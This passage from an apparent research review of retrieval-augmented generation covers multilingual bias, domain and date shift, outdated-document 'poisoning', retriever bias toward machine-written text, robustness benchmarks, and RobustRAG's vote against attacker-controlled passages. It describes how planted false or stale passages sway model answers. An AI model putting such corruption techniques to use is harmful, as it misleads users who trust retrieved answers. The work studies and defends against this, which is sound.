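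Answers can be consistent across languages and still be slanted. Searching only in English gave the most consistent answers, but it gives every user the same sources and therefore much the same slant. Adding languages can also spread a slant, because the side with more or clearer pages enters answers in languages where it was previously absent. When Li and colleagues gave models passages from a language other than the question's, the geopolitical bias reversed. On Crimea, GPT-4o mini favoured Russia without retrieval and Ukraine with it, because most of the retrieved passages supported Ukraine. Much of the international community would regard that as a correction, but a one-sided set of false passages would shift answers in the same way.

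A model may give different answers to the same question in different languages, even when it is given the same passages. In one test, the prompts for every language included the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. GPT-4o used it to support Vietnam's claim when the question was in Vietnamese and China's when the question was in simplified Chinese. A search across all languages may also return passages in very few of them. For English questions, 93.9% of the retrieved passages were in English.

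To test the effect of translation, Park and Lee retrieved Wikipedia passages in several languages, then either left them as they were or translated them all into one language. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, scored by how many of the three-character sequences in the correct answer also appear in the model's answer.

| Question | Passages left in mixed languages | All in English | All in the question's language | DKM-RAG |
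|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Chinese | 28.5 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 44.5 |
| Korean | 37.2 | 26.5 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

Translating the passages into the question's language helped greatly with Chinese and Korean and had no effect for English. But the score depends on the language of the answer as well as its accuracy. A model that reads English passages and answers a Korean question with a name in Latin letters may be right and still score close to zero. Translated passages show the model how to write the name in Korean, so some of the gain comes from using the expected script. This still helps a user who reads only Korean, though it doesn't mean that the model understood more.

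The last column shows Park and Lee's remedy, Dual Knowledge Multilingual RAG (DKM-RAG). It translates the passages, has a language model rewrite each one using its parametric knowledge, and gives the generator both versions. On Korean questions, Llama scored 49.9 with the translations alone, 45.6 with the rewritten passages alone and 55.0 with both. Four different generators scored within 0.2 points of one another under DKM-RAG, which suggests that the prepared text determined the score almost regardless of the generator.

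DKM-RAG has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Its rewritten passages mix information from the document with information from the model's training, and a reader who follows the citation can't tell which is which. The test also used general-knowledge questions, which models can often answer from training. For very recent news, the rewriter would have little to add and could replace a correct new figure with an old one. Plain translation avoids this problem. It should also weaken the preference for passages in the question's language, since all the passages would then be in that language, but Ki and colleagues did not test it as a remedy in *Where's Waldo?*.

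### False claims in smaller languages and translated copies

None of these studies follows a real-world false claim that circulates mainly in a lower-resource language, one with relatively little text for training and search. But their results suggest that a false article in the user's language has a large advantage over a true account in English. In the version of *Where's Waldo?* with the roles exchanged, the eight models gave the original fact for only 15.6 to 28.7% of the questions asked in the language of the altered article. These averages include French and Chinese, but in the open models, whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the preference for the article in the question's language was strongest in lower-resource languages such as Bengali.

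The shift to English sources that Suzgun and colleagues observed in Hindi could help or harm. It would help if an English page refuted a false local claim and the retriever ranked that page above those repeating the claim. If only a local newsroom had checked the claim, a system that relied on English pages would miss the correction. Languages with few reliable pages are also more likely to have data voids, and it is hard to predict how a model will use the pages it finds in them. In BordIRLines, the share of GPT-4o's citations that went to passages in the question's language ranged from 0 to 100% across lower-resource languages, compared with 20 to 60% across higher-resource ones.

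Translation also makes copies harder to recognise. An article and its Turkish translation have almost no words in common, so a comparison of wording treats them as unrelated. The translation may also round a number, spell a name differently or drop a quotation, which makes the two texts look like separate reporters' accounts. Language editions like the Pravda network's also have different site names and addresses. Searching in all languages then gives a single claim several chances to appear in the top k results.

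Like a paraphrase, a translation adds no evidence if the original is already in the prompt. Models that overcount paraphrases may overcount translations too, but the studies of language preference did not test translated copies.

Multilingual embeddings can place a text close to its translation, but they also place independent reports of the same event close together, so detecting copies requires further clues, such as a shared mistake. Until an operator has checked for copies, the number of languages in a set of passages is poor evidence of how many sources the passages come from. This limits the benefit Li and colleagues found in multilingual retrieval, because that benefit depended on Wikipedia editions with largely separate authors.

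## When the subject domain or the date changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the questions and documents that engineers built a RAG system on and those it handles in use. The subject can change when a company installs the system in another department, and the date can change when the system stays in use for years. A shift can lower accuracy at several stages of the system, and fixing one stage does little for the others.

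### From an encyclopedia to a hospital

Suppose engineers tune a system on questions that Wikipedia can answer, then install it in a hospital. The change in questions mostly affects the generator. Encyclopedia questions tend to ask for a name or a date, whereas a doctor may ask whether a drug suits a patient with two other conditions. A generator trained to give short answers may name the drug and leave out the exceptions, even when its prompt contains the right passages.

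Splitting documents into 100-word passages for the index works better in some domains than in others. A Wikipedia paragraph often makes sense by itself, but a treatment guideline may recommend a drug on one page and list the patients who must not take it ten pages later. A passage can then contain the recommendation without the warning.

Vocabulary mainly affects retrieval. If a question uses "heart attack" and the guideline uses "myocardial infarction", even a vector retriever can match them only if it learned the connection in training. Unfamiliar terms can also confuse the generator. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its 13-domain benchmark. The question was whether the protein APOBEC3B is mainly in a cell's nucleus or its cytoplasm. One passage described "A3B" as predominantly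 nuclear, and another placed a related protein, APOBEC3G, in the cytoplasm. The model answered that APOBEC3B is predominantly cytoplasmic.

The rule for what counts as a good source matters when a system aggregates passages that disagree. Two Wikipedia articles may deserve about equal trust, but a current medical guideline outweighs a report on a single patient. In law, one ruling by a higher court can overturn an older ruling that hundreds of pages still quote, so a generator that follows the majority of its passages would give the outdated answer.

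In the benchmark, the weakest stage varies by domain. When Misrahi and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with documents known to be relevant, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 82.7% on general questions but only from 77.5% to 78.0% on biomedical ones, so a better retriever would hardly have helped with the biomedical questions.

A retriever that does well in one domain can do badly in another. On general questions, Llama 3 8B scored 68.2% with passages from a vector retriever and 53.1% with passages from BM25. On questions about university course syllabi, it scored 27.2% with the vector retriever and 55.5% with BM25. With no passages, it scored about 40%, which was better than with the vector retriever. This is probably because each question names a course by its code, which BM25 can match exactly, while a vector retriever may return another course's grading rules.

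### Why a lower score may only mean a harder subject

If a system scores 90% on encyclopedia questions and 75% on medical ones, the shift isn't necessarily responsible for the 15-point difference. Medical questions may just be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separated the two explanations with two measures:

source drop = score in the old domain − score in the new domain

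target drop = score of a model trained on the new domain − score in the new domain

Suppose a model trained on medical questions would have scored 80%. The source drop is 15 points but the target drop is only 5, so the other 10 points reflect medical questions being harder. If the medical model would have scored 70% instead, the target drop is −5, which means the model trained on the encyclopedia is better and the shift has done no harm.

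Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts in 21 older models, none of them RAG systems. Large drops from the score in the old domain often came from moves to harder domains. When fine-tuned models answered questions, their score in a new domain correlated at 0.68 with the score of a model trained there, and at −0.06 with their score in the old domain. A good score on encyclopedia questions is therefore a poor guide to performance in a hospital, and an operator needs hospital questions with known answers to estimate it.

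### Training a generator on general questions

Misrahi and colleagues tested whether a generator that learns to use passages on general questions can also do so in other subject domains. Their training set had about 450,000 general questions, each with five retrieved documents. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the reference answer, which was usually a few words long. In sequence-level distillation, a second model, Mistral 7B, wrote a fuller answer from the same question and documents, and the model being trained learned to reproduce that answer.

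The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Questions | No extra training | Fine-tuned on short answers | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| Web search trivia | 75% | 82% | 80% |
| Biomedical | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Film plots, syllabi and technical support | 49% | 49% | 54% |
| Questions with long answers | 61% | 49% | 67% |
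| Average over all datasets | 61% | 58% | 66% |

Fine-tuning on short answers helped most on questions like those in the training set, but lowered scores by 12 points on questions that need long answers. Much of that loss probably came from the model learning to write short answers, and had little to do with how it used its passages. Its answers to these questions contained 42% of the words in the reference answers before fine-tuning and only 7% afterwards.

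Distillation avoided this problem and gave the best average. Llama ended up ahead of Mistral 7B in every group except general questions, so it did not gain simply by copying a better model. But the judge may score fuller answers higher, and the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Newer generators may gain less from such training.

### A learned filter inside and outside its training domain

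Another approach is to leave the generator unchanged and train a filter that decides how much of each passage reaches it. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, built a filter that works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It does not put the passages in the prompt. A separate network turns each token into a vector c, and the filter gives the token a weight

w = μ · σ(a · [c; h] + b),

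where h is the generator's internal state as it prepares to answer, [c; h] is the two vectors joined end to end, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The filter then adds the weighted vectors to the generator's internal state. Training sets a, b and μ. The factor μ depends only on the token's position among the retrieved passages, so it can pick up habits of the training data, such as how often the top-ranked passage has the answer. Those habits may not hold in another domain.

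Chen and colleagues tested the filter on four sets of general questions. They first trained it on questions from the same set, then trained it on 150,000 general examples and tested it with no further training. They also tested the generally trained filter on five sets of biomedical questions. The general scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the biomedical scores are accuracy.

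| Model | General, standard RAG | General, filter trained in domain | General, filter trained elsewhere | Biomedical, standard RAG | Biomedical, filter trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 30.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 69.1% | 70.0% |

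Training the filter on different data lowered its scores on the general questions by 2.2 to 3.8 points. The test questions were the same, so this is a target drop and can't be explained by harder questions. Chen and colleagues compare the filter trained on different data only with two other trained methods, and it beats both. Standard RAG is also a fair comparison because it needs no training, and it scores slightly higher than the filter for two of the four models.

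In biomedicine, the filter beat standard RAG by 1.0 to 2.8 points. No filter was trained on medical questions, so the target drop there is unknown. The documents still came from Wikipedia, so only the questions had shifted. Wikipedia passages helped little with these questions, since standard RAG beat the same models without retrieval by at most about one point. By contrast, abstracts from the medical database PubMed raised Llama 3 8B from 64% to 76% on one biomedical set in the benchmark by Misrahi and colleagues. The filter may do better or worse on medical documents, which contain more useful evidence to keep.

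In the earlier *RETRO-LI* paper, Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024) gave a small model a new document index for each domain but did not change the model itself. Adding random noise to the retrieved text during training improved the model's predictions of text in the new domains by about 1% or less, roughly the variation between training runs. They did not test whether the noise helped the model answer questions.

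### Documents that were once true

Facts change even if a system stays in one domain. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Archives of legal commentary contain many pages about the old doctrine that were correct when written, and a system that retrieves one may give an outdated answer.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals from official sources in medicine, law, software and platform policy. For questions that a model answered correctly without documents, they counted how often one outdated document made the answer wrong. With a neutral prompt, this happened for 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. An instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test,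 GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials.

The neutral rates are the fairer measure, because a model that obeys the instruction is doing what the operator asked. Each document also contained only a year and a one-line recommendation. A real guideline from 2010 would contain more signs of its age, but also more arguments for its advice.

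Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models use dates to recognise outdated rules, using 50 reversals for which they knew when the old rule had ended. They gave four models the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the rule was still in force the first time and had ended by the second. The models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A publication date shows when a rule was written but not when it ended, so without the end date the models lacked the more useful information.

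Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied what happens when old and current passages appear together. They compared monthly editions of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, wrote questions about them, and built a search engine that held both versions of each article. The top five results included an outdated document for 88% of the questions and a current one for 87%. Penalizing older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. A penalty based on age alone also lowers the rank of old pages that are still correct.

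The generators, which were open models from 2024, also handled outdated passages poorly. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4%. Adding one outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading ones to 15%, although the prompt dated every passage and instructed the model to prefer the newest. Sorting the passages by date did not help consistently. Llama scored 88% with the newest passage first and 74% with it last, while Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newest last, scoring 62% rather than 41%. The old and current passages in this test were nearly identical because they came from two versions of the same article. Outdated pages on the web differ more from current ones, which could make them easier to recognise as outdated or harder to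 connect to the current ones.

Operators can also use dates to rerank documents before the generator reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that favours recent documents, with one current document and two outdated ones per question. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The reranker helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour an outdated document.

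### Recent changes and breaking news

A model most needs a current document when a fact has changed since the model was trained. Ahmed and colleagues found that, without documents, 12 models correctly answered almost all questions about long-settled medical reversals. On recent reversals, GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty may again explain part of the gap.

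Breaking news is harder still, because there may be no settled account to retrieve. An hour after an event, a search may return one report and five copies of it. Ranking recent pages higher promotes all six, and an end date can't help when nothing has replaced the first report. The news test by Suzgun and colleagues did not cover this situation, because the BBC had already published a story containing the answer to each question. In the first hour, the most accurate reply may be that only one source has reported the event.

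### Machine-written pages in the index

Archives also change as publishers use language models to write more of their pages. Researchers can test retrievers for bias toward such text by pairing human-written passages with machine-written versions that say nearly the same thing and comparing their ranks. Neural retrievers have often ranked the machine-written versions higher. Earlier explanations include similarities between the networks inside retrievers and language models, and a tendency to score text higher when it is easy to predict.

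Two studies from 2026 attribute retrievers' preference for machine-written text largely to training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that *relevance supervision*, in which a retriever learns from examples of relevant passages, can teach it to use stylistic features as a shortcut. Machine-written text then ranks higher because it has more of those features. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compares retrievers before and after such training, using a score that is negative when machine-written text ranks better. A retriever called E5 scored −117 on scientific claims and +51 on general questions before supervised training, and −23 and −29 afterwards. After training, E5 therefore preferred machine-written text on both, but its preference on scientific claims was much weaker than before,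 so training can't be the only cause.

If both versions of a passage say the same thing, the preference affects only which page gets the citation, but it affects the answer when a careful human-written page and a careless machine-written one disagree. Machine-written pages can also be dependent without copying, because publishers that use the same model may all publish its mistakes.

### Why defences may not transfer

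Defences learn from examples too, and a new domain can make those examples misleading. Take a filter that keeps 90% of reliable passages and 10% of unreliable ones. If 80% of the retrieved passages are reliable, about 97% of those that get through are reliable. In a domain where only 30% are reliable, the same filter lets through a set that is about 79% reliable. The filter may also get worse at its job. If unreliable pages in the new domain look more professional and it keeps 30% of them, only about 56% of what gets through is reliable. (These numbers are invented.)

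The signs of a good source also differ between domains. A credibility score tuned on encyclopedia questions may favour official publishers and penalise forums. In software, a forum post from last week may be right when the official manual describes an old version. The outdated documents that Ahmed and colleagues used were all based on official sources, so a score that depends only on the publisher would have accepted them. A preference for recent pages would demote many of them, but in law it could also demote an old ruling that is still in force.

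Training can protect a model against one kind of noise but not another. Misrahi and colleagues trained a distilled version of Llama 3.2 1B with random documents mixed into its passages. When they replaced four of its five passages with random ones, the model kept 98% of its accuracy on general questions, compared with 87% without this training. But when they gave it 20 retrieved passages instead of five, it kept 91%, compared with 95% without the training. The passages ranked sixth to twentieth are usually close to the subject, so they are harder to recognise as irrelevant than random documents.

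Protection against misinformation may not carry over even between closely related subjects. This is one possible reason for the gap Amirshahi and colleagues found between COVID-19 and general health questions. An operator who moves a filter to a new domain should therefore remeasure how many reliable and unreliable passages it keeps, using passages labelled by someone who knows the subject.

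## How robustness is tested, and what the scores show

Anyone who tests a RAG system has to decide where the passages come from, whether the system searches for them itself, how many are false, and which responses count as correct. These decisions can determine whether a model looks robust or fragile.

### Edited passages and real ones

The easiest way to get a false passage is to edit a true one. Researchers then know exactly what changed and can compare the model's answers to the two versions. But the edits may not work as planned. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a test set in which GPT-4o inserted conflicts into material from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A human check of 100 samples found that 91% of the insertions were accurate, so about 9% of the items may not test what was intended. The paper warns that edited sets can be unrepresentative and contain traces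 of the editing, and it bases its main conclusions on sets it calls naturally occurring. One of these is ConflictQA, which Hagström and colleagues classify as synthetic because language models wrote much of its text.

In 2024, Hagström and colleagues tested how retrieved passages change a model's verdicts on claims. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 fact-checked claims with 5,490 passages, most of them from web searches. They scored each passage by how far it moved the model's probabilities for the verdicts "True", "False" and "None", as a share of the largest possible move. For example, if a supporting passage raises the probability of "True" from 0.4 to 0.7, it produces half of the possible rise of 0.6 and scores 0.5 for that verdict. The passage's total score is the average across the three verdicts, with moves in the wrong direction counted as negative, so it runs from −1 to 1.

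Two small models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, responded differently to passages in DRUID than to those in two synthetic sets, ConflictQA and CounterFact. On the synthetic sets, the models followed supporting passages much more than refuting ones, and refuting passages often moved their answers in the opposite direction from the evidence. This seldom happened on DRUID, where supporting passages also had less influence. The synthetic sets therefore exaggerated how much the models relied on supporting text and how much they resisted refuting text. Word overlap between claim and passage predicted the influence of supporting passages in ConflictQA, but hardly at all in DRUID.

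DRUID isn't a neutral sample of the web either. For each claim, Hagström and colleagues included the fact-checker's own summary among up to five passages. The models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more closely than others, but a user who asks about a new rumour won't find a fact-checker's summary of it.

Test designers must also decide how many of the retrieved passages are false. Planting a single false article, as Shah and Ozgur do in their artificial webs, tests whether one falsehood can change an answer. Varying the share of false passages measures how the harm grows as that share rises. Neither method gives the expected harm in use, which also depends on how often the operator's own searches return false passages.

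### Live search and questions chosen for difficulty

Tests that use fixed passages give every system the same evidence, and other researchers can repeat them later. These tests leave out the retriever and the decision to search again. Tests that use live search include both, but two systems may read different pages, and the search engine may be the cause of a low score.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models with live search, using questions that researchers wrote to have one verifiable answer but to bring up conflicting or unhelpful results. The core set, Seal-0, contains 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the small versions of both and Llama 4 Scout all failed in 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard adds 143 difficult questions that did not meet that standard. The table shows the share of correct answers, with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 at their high reasoning setting.

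| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| o3 | not tested | 14.4% | not tested | 32.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 because of how the questions were selected, so its score can't be compared with those of models that weren't used in the selection. Seal-0 has only 111 questions, so GPT-5's score of 43.2% has a margin of error of about nine points. GPT-5 answered only two more questions correctly than GPT-5 mini. These models date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

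Search halved DeepSeek R1's overall score on Seal-Hard. The score rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about 2025 but fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about the years before 2024. Search supplied a few facts the model lacked but spoiled many answers it would otherwise have got right. DeepSeek R1 received Google results in its prompt, whereas the OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's built-in search, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the search method.

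SealQA measures other skills besides resistance to misleading results. When Pham and colleagues gave models only a document that contained or implied the answer, GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% of the Seal-Hard questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 49.2%. Many questions require counting, reading a chart or telling similar events apart, which is hard even with perfect evidence. Accuracy was also somewhat lower when search results contained no correct answer than when they mixed correct and misleading answers. With search, o3 scored 30.0% in the first case and 34.7% in the second.

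The Seal-Hard questions were also hard for people. Five researchers, who had up to 15 minutes per question, averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and the best scored 64.0%. GPT-5 scored about the same as the best researcher, but on the full set rather than that sample.

### When abstaining is correct

If every question has an answer, a system that guesses will never do worse than one that admits it doesn't know. *RARE*, by Zeng and colleagues, deals with this by first asking the model each question without passages. Its rules, called RARE-Met, then set the correct response:

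| Passages | Model knows the answer without them | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Do not contain the answer | Correct answer | State that the information is not available |

Zeng and colleagues vary both the question and the passages. They add typing errors, swap words, change the grammar or insert irrelevant details in the question. The passages may be the original text, a version reworded by translating it into another language and back, a version with the answer deleted, or the top three results from each of three retrievers. The overall score is

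robustness = (combinations of question and passages with a correct response) / (all combinations).

They also report three narrower scores. For query robustness, they vary the question but keep the original passage. For document robustness, they do the reverse, and for retrieval robustness they use only the retrievers' results. They tested nine models, six of which are in the table, on 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and housing programmes.

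| Model | Query | Document | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6% | 49.9% | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.1% | 46.9% | 59.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.5% | 43.8% | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.7% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 47.2% | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 39.5% | 35.1% | 42.2% |

Of the nine models, Qwen3-14B had the highest overall score, ahead of larger ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that document robustness is the weakest point for every generator, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower on retrieval than on document robustness. The low document scores may come partly from the prompt, which instructed models to answer strictly from the passages and to return "no such info" if these were unrelated to the question. Under RARE-Met, a model that knows the answer is supposed to give it even when the passage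 lacks it, so a model could lose points for obeying the prompt.

The scores measure accuracy under varied conditions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the variations lowered accuracy much. No model scored above 64.5% even when the prompt included the original passage and only the wording of the question changed. Some questions must be hard, or the scoring must be too strict, regardless of the condition.

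The experiment also does not test resistance to falsehood, because Zeng and colleagues deleted answers rather than replacing them with wrong ones. Their definition does cover incorrect passages, but in that case it may be impossible to meet. If a model has no other information about a subject, one plausible false passage gives it no more reason to abstain than a true one would.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests whether systems still cover claims in a document collection that contradict the model's parametric knowledge. A model that always followed its documents could do well on this test but badly on the edited passages of Zhou and colleagues.

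Contested questions have no single answer to score against, and researchers must first establish that the passages disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) presents the passages one at a time and counts a conflict if they lead to different answers. The reader can be a person or a model, but a misread passage also counts as a conflict. Naphade kept a question in GroupQA only if at least one document affirmed the answer and at least one denied it. This guarantees disagreement, but it means the set cannot be used to estimate how often disagreement occurs.

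When sources conflict, a response needs more than one score. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) scores the quality of the answers separately from whether the response identifies which answers conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into claims and compares each one with every document, because a check that stops at the first supporting document would miss a contradicting one. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each conflict item by whether the system should answer, explain the disagreement or abstain. It also includes questions without conflicts to test whether a cautious system withholds valid answers, since a system that always abstained would otherwise look safe.

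### One fact in several places

Many benchmarks mark a single "gold" passage as the evidence for each answer. If the same fact appears in another passage, a retriever that finds that other passage gets no credit. Cho and Lee (2026), in a separate paper also called *RARE*, found that the share of facts appearing in more than one passage was 1.4% in a Wikipedia collection, 25.1% in US federal law, 49.7% in patents and 63.2% in company filings.

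They then built questions for which any passage containing the required fact counts as correct. When a question needed four facts, a strong retriever's top ten results included all four for 66.4% of the Wikipedia questions, but for only 27.9% of those on patents, 8.5% on company filings and 5.0% on law. Repetition can't fully explain these differences, because company filings repeat far more facts than the law does, yet the retriever scored higher on them. Over questions of all lengths, BM25 also did better on patents (55.6%) than on Wikipedia (44.2%).

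In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked how much single-gold scoring distorts existing benchmarks for long documents with charts and tables. In one report, the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark accepts only the chart on page 7. In the two benchmarks they sampled, 19.5% and 28.1% of questions had at least one copy of the evidence that the benchmark did not accept. Claude labelled the copies, and a human review suggests that it missed some and that the true share is nearer a third.

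The distortion is large for questions whose evidence has a copy on another page. On 46 such questions, BM25 ranked the marked evidence first 19.6% of the time, but ranked some valid page first 43.5% of the time. Over all 208 questions, crediting copies added only three to five points per retriever. It also reversed 11.4% of the pairwise comparisons on citations among 65 competitive systems. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from ninth to nineteenth. The original rule had favoured systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient passage.

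A common way to find out which evidence an answer depends on is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. Copies also make this test less reliable. When Yuan and colleagues covered the marked region in documents that contained a copy, 93.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known instance, 53.1% stayed correct. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but three other models showed the same pattern. Naphade used this kind of test to check which document had persuaded a model, but it would give misleading results for any question whose documents repeat one another.

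Accepting every copy as correct fixes the scoring of retrieval but does not measure dependence. A company's revenue may appear in both the summary and the accounts of the same filing, giving two valid passages from one source. The corrected labels would look the same if the second passage were an auditor's independent confirmation. Most datasets do not distinguish these cases. Hagström and colleagues labelled the passages in DRUID for relevance and stance and, where they could, checked the reliability of the website, but they did not record whether two passages share an origin. GroupQA likewise counts documents rather than sources. Where the majority of documents is usually right, a system that counts copies as votes may outscore one that discounts them.

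### A test that separates the causes

Finding out why a system fails would require varying the number of outlets and the number of sources independently. The design below does this with questions about invented events, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. Each source is right 65% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and the prompt includes this figure. Neutral passages keep the prompt the same length in every condition except the one without passages. The fourth column gives the probability that a perfect reader would assign to the false answer.

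| Condition | True passages | False passages | Justified probability of the false answer | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Baseline |
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | Benefit of retrieval, against no retrieval |
| One false report | 2 | 1 | 0.35 | Harm from a false report, against clean |
| Copied report | 2 | 4 from one source | 0.35 | Number of outlets, against one false report |
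| Separate reports | 2 | 4 from four sources | 0.78 | Number of sources, against copied report |
| Translated copies | 2 | 4 from one source, in another language | 0.35 | Language, against copied report |

A model that only counts passages would give the false answer a probability of 0.78 in all of the last three conditions. A model that treated all agreement as copying would also merge the two true reports, leaving one report on each side and a probability of 0.50 in all three. Only a model that can recognise sources and use that information would match the justified probabilities in the column. The researcher should therefore score how far a model's probability is from the justified one, because plain accuracy would penalise a model for correctly following the evidence in the condition with separate reports, where the evidence favours the false answer.

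The passages must contain enough evidence for the model to tell copies from separate reports. For example, separate reports could name different witnesses, while copies could share a quotation or an odd mistake. Testers should swap the true and false answers in half of the prompts, so that a model can't score well just by preferring one wording. They should also vary the order of the passages.

Comparing domains requires a different method, because a medical question can't be turned into a legal one and remain the same question. Raw scores would mix the effect of the domain with the difficulty of its questions, the problem that Calderon and colleagues identified. Researchers can instead measure how much copying changes the answers within each domain and compare those changes. The same approach shows whether copying does more damage in one language than another.

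Three conditions with false passages, two languages for the question, two for the false passages, two assignments of the answers and two orders make 48 versions of each question, or 9,600 prompts for 200 questions. The answers to the 48 versions of a question are not independent, so the margin of error has to be calculated from the 200 questions rather than the 9,600 prompts.

*Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfali and Östling, 2025) covers parts of this design. Kurfali and Östling hid three incompatible statements in long documents and varied their position, repetition, layout and relevance to the subject. Models almost always chose one answer without signalling any doubt. But repeating a statement doesn't show what happens when more outlets or more sources report it. A full test would also need a second stage in which the system has to find the same passages in a searchable index.

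### Leaked answers, automatic judges and ageing

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can enter a model's training data, and an agent with live search may find the answer key. Pham and colleagues ran GPT-5 after releasing SealQA and say they could not rule out either problem. GPT-5's high score without search, 37.8% on Seal-Hard, could reflect better knowledge or leaked answers. Questions about invented events avoid leaks as long as they stay private or researchers write new ones. Zeng and colleagues can generate questions from new filings automatically, so old questions are easy to replace.

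Automatically generated questions contain errors. Cho and Lee used a language model to discard faulty questions, then had people check 240 of its decisions. Of the 120 questions the model had passed, 12 had a flaw. The model had also rejected many sound questions, which matters less for the validity of the test.

The reliability of an automatic judge depends on what it has to decide. In SealQA, GPT-4o mini only compared an answer with a reference, and it agreed with human ratings on 98 of 100 answers. Yuan and colleagues gave two open models the harder task of deciding whether a passage by itself proves a fact. One model missed 42% of the valid links between passages and facts, and 35% of the links the other accepted were wrong. Simple matching of numbers and phrases was much worse, with 79% of its links wrong. A judge for conflicting evidence has to make several such decisions about each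 response, so people need to check it on that task.

Scores on a live-web test also become harder to compare over time. About a quarter of SealQA's questions have answers that typically change within a year, and Pham and colleagues record when each answer is due for review. An old answer key would mark correct new answers as wrong, but updating the key changes the test, so scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. New web pages may also explain or debunk what was obscure when someone wrote the question. Researchers can reduce these problems by saving every page each system reads, then giving the saved pages to a newer generator to see whether its answers improve on the same evidence.

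## Voting across passages and weighting sources by reliability

When all the retrieved passages are in one prompt, a single false passage can affect how the model reads the others. A system can prevent this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then counting the answers. A simple count gives every passage the same weight, even if its publisher is unreliable or many other passages come from the same source. Later methods therefore try to estimate how reliable each source is.

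### A vote with a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which is designed for cases where an attacker controls a limited number of the retrieved passages and can write anything in them. RobustRAG splits the passages into separate groups. The main experiments used ten passages, each in its own group. The model answers the question from each group alone, so a corrupted passage can affect only its own group's answer. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know".

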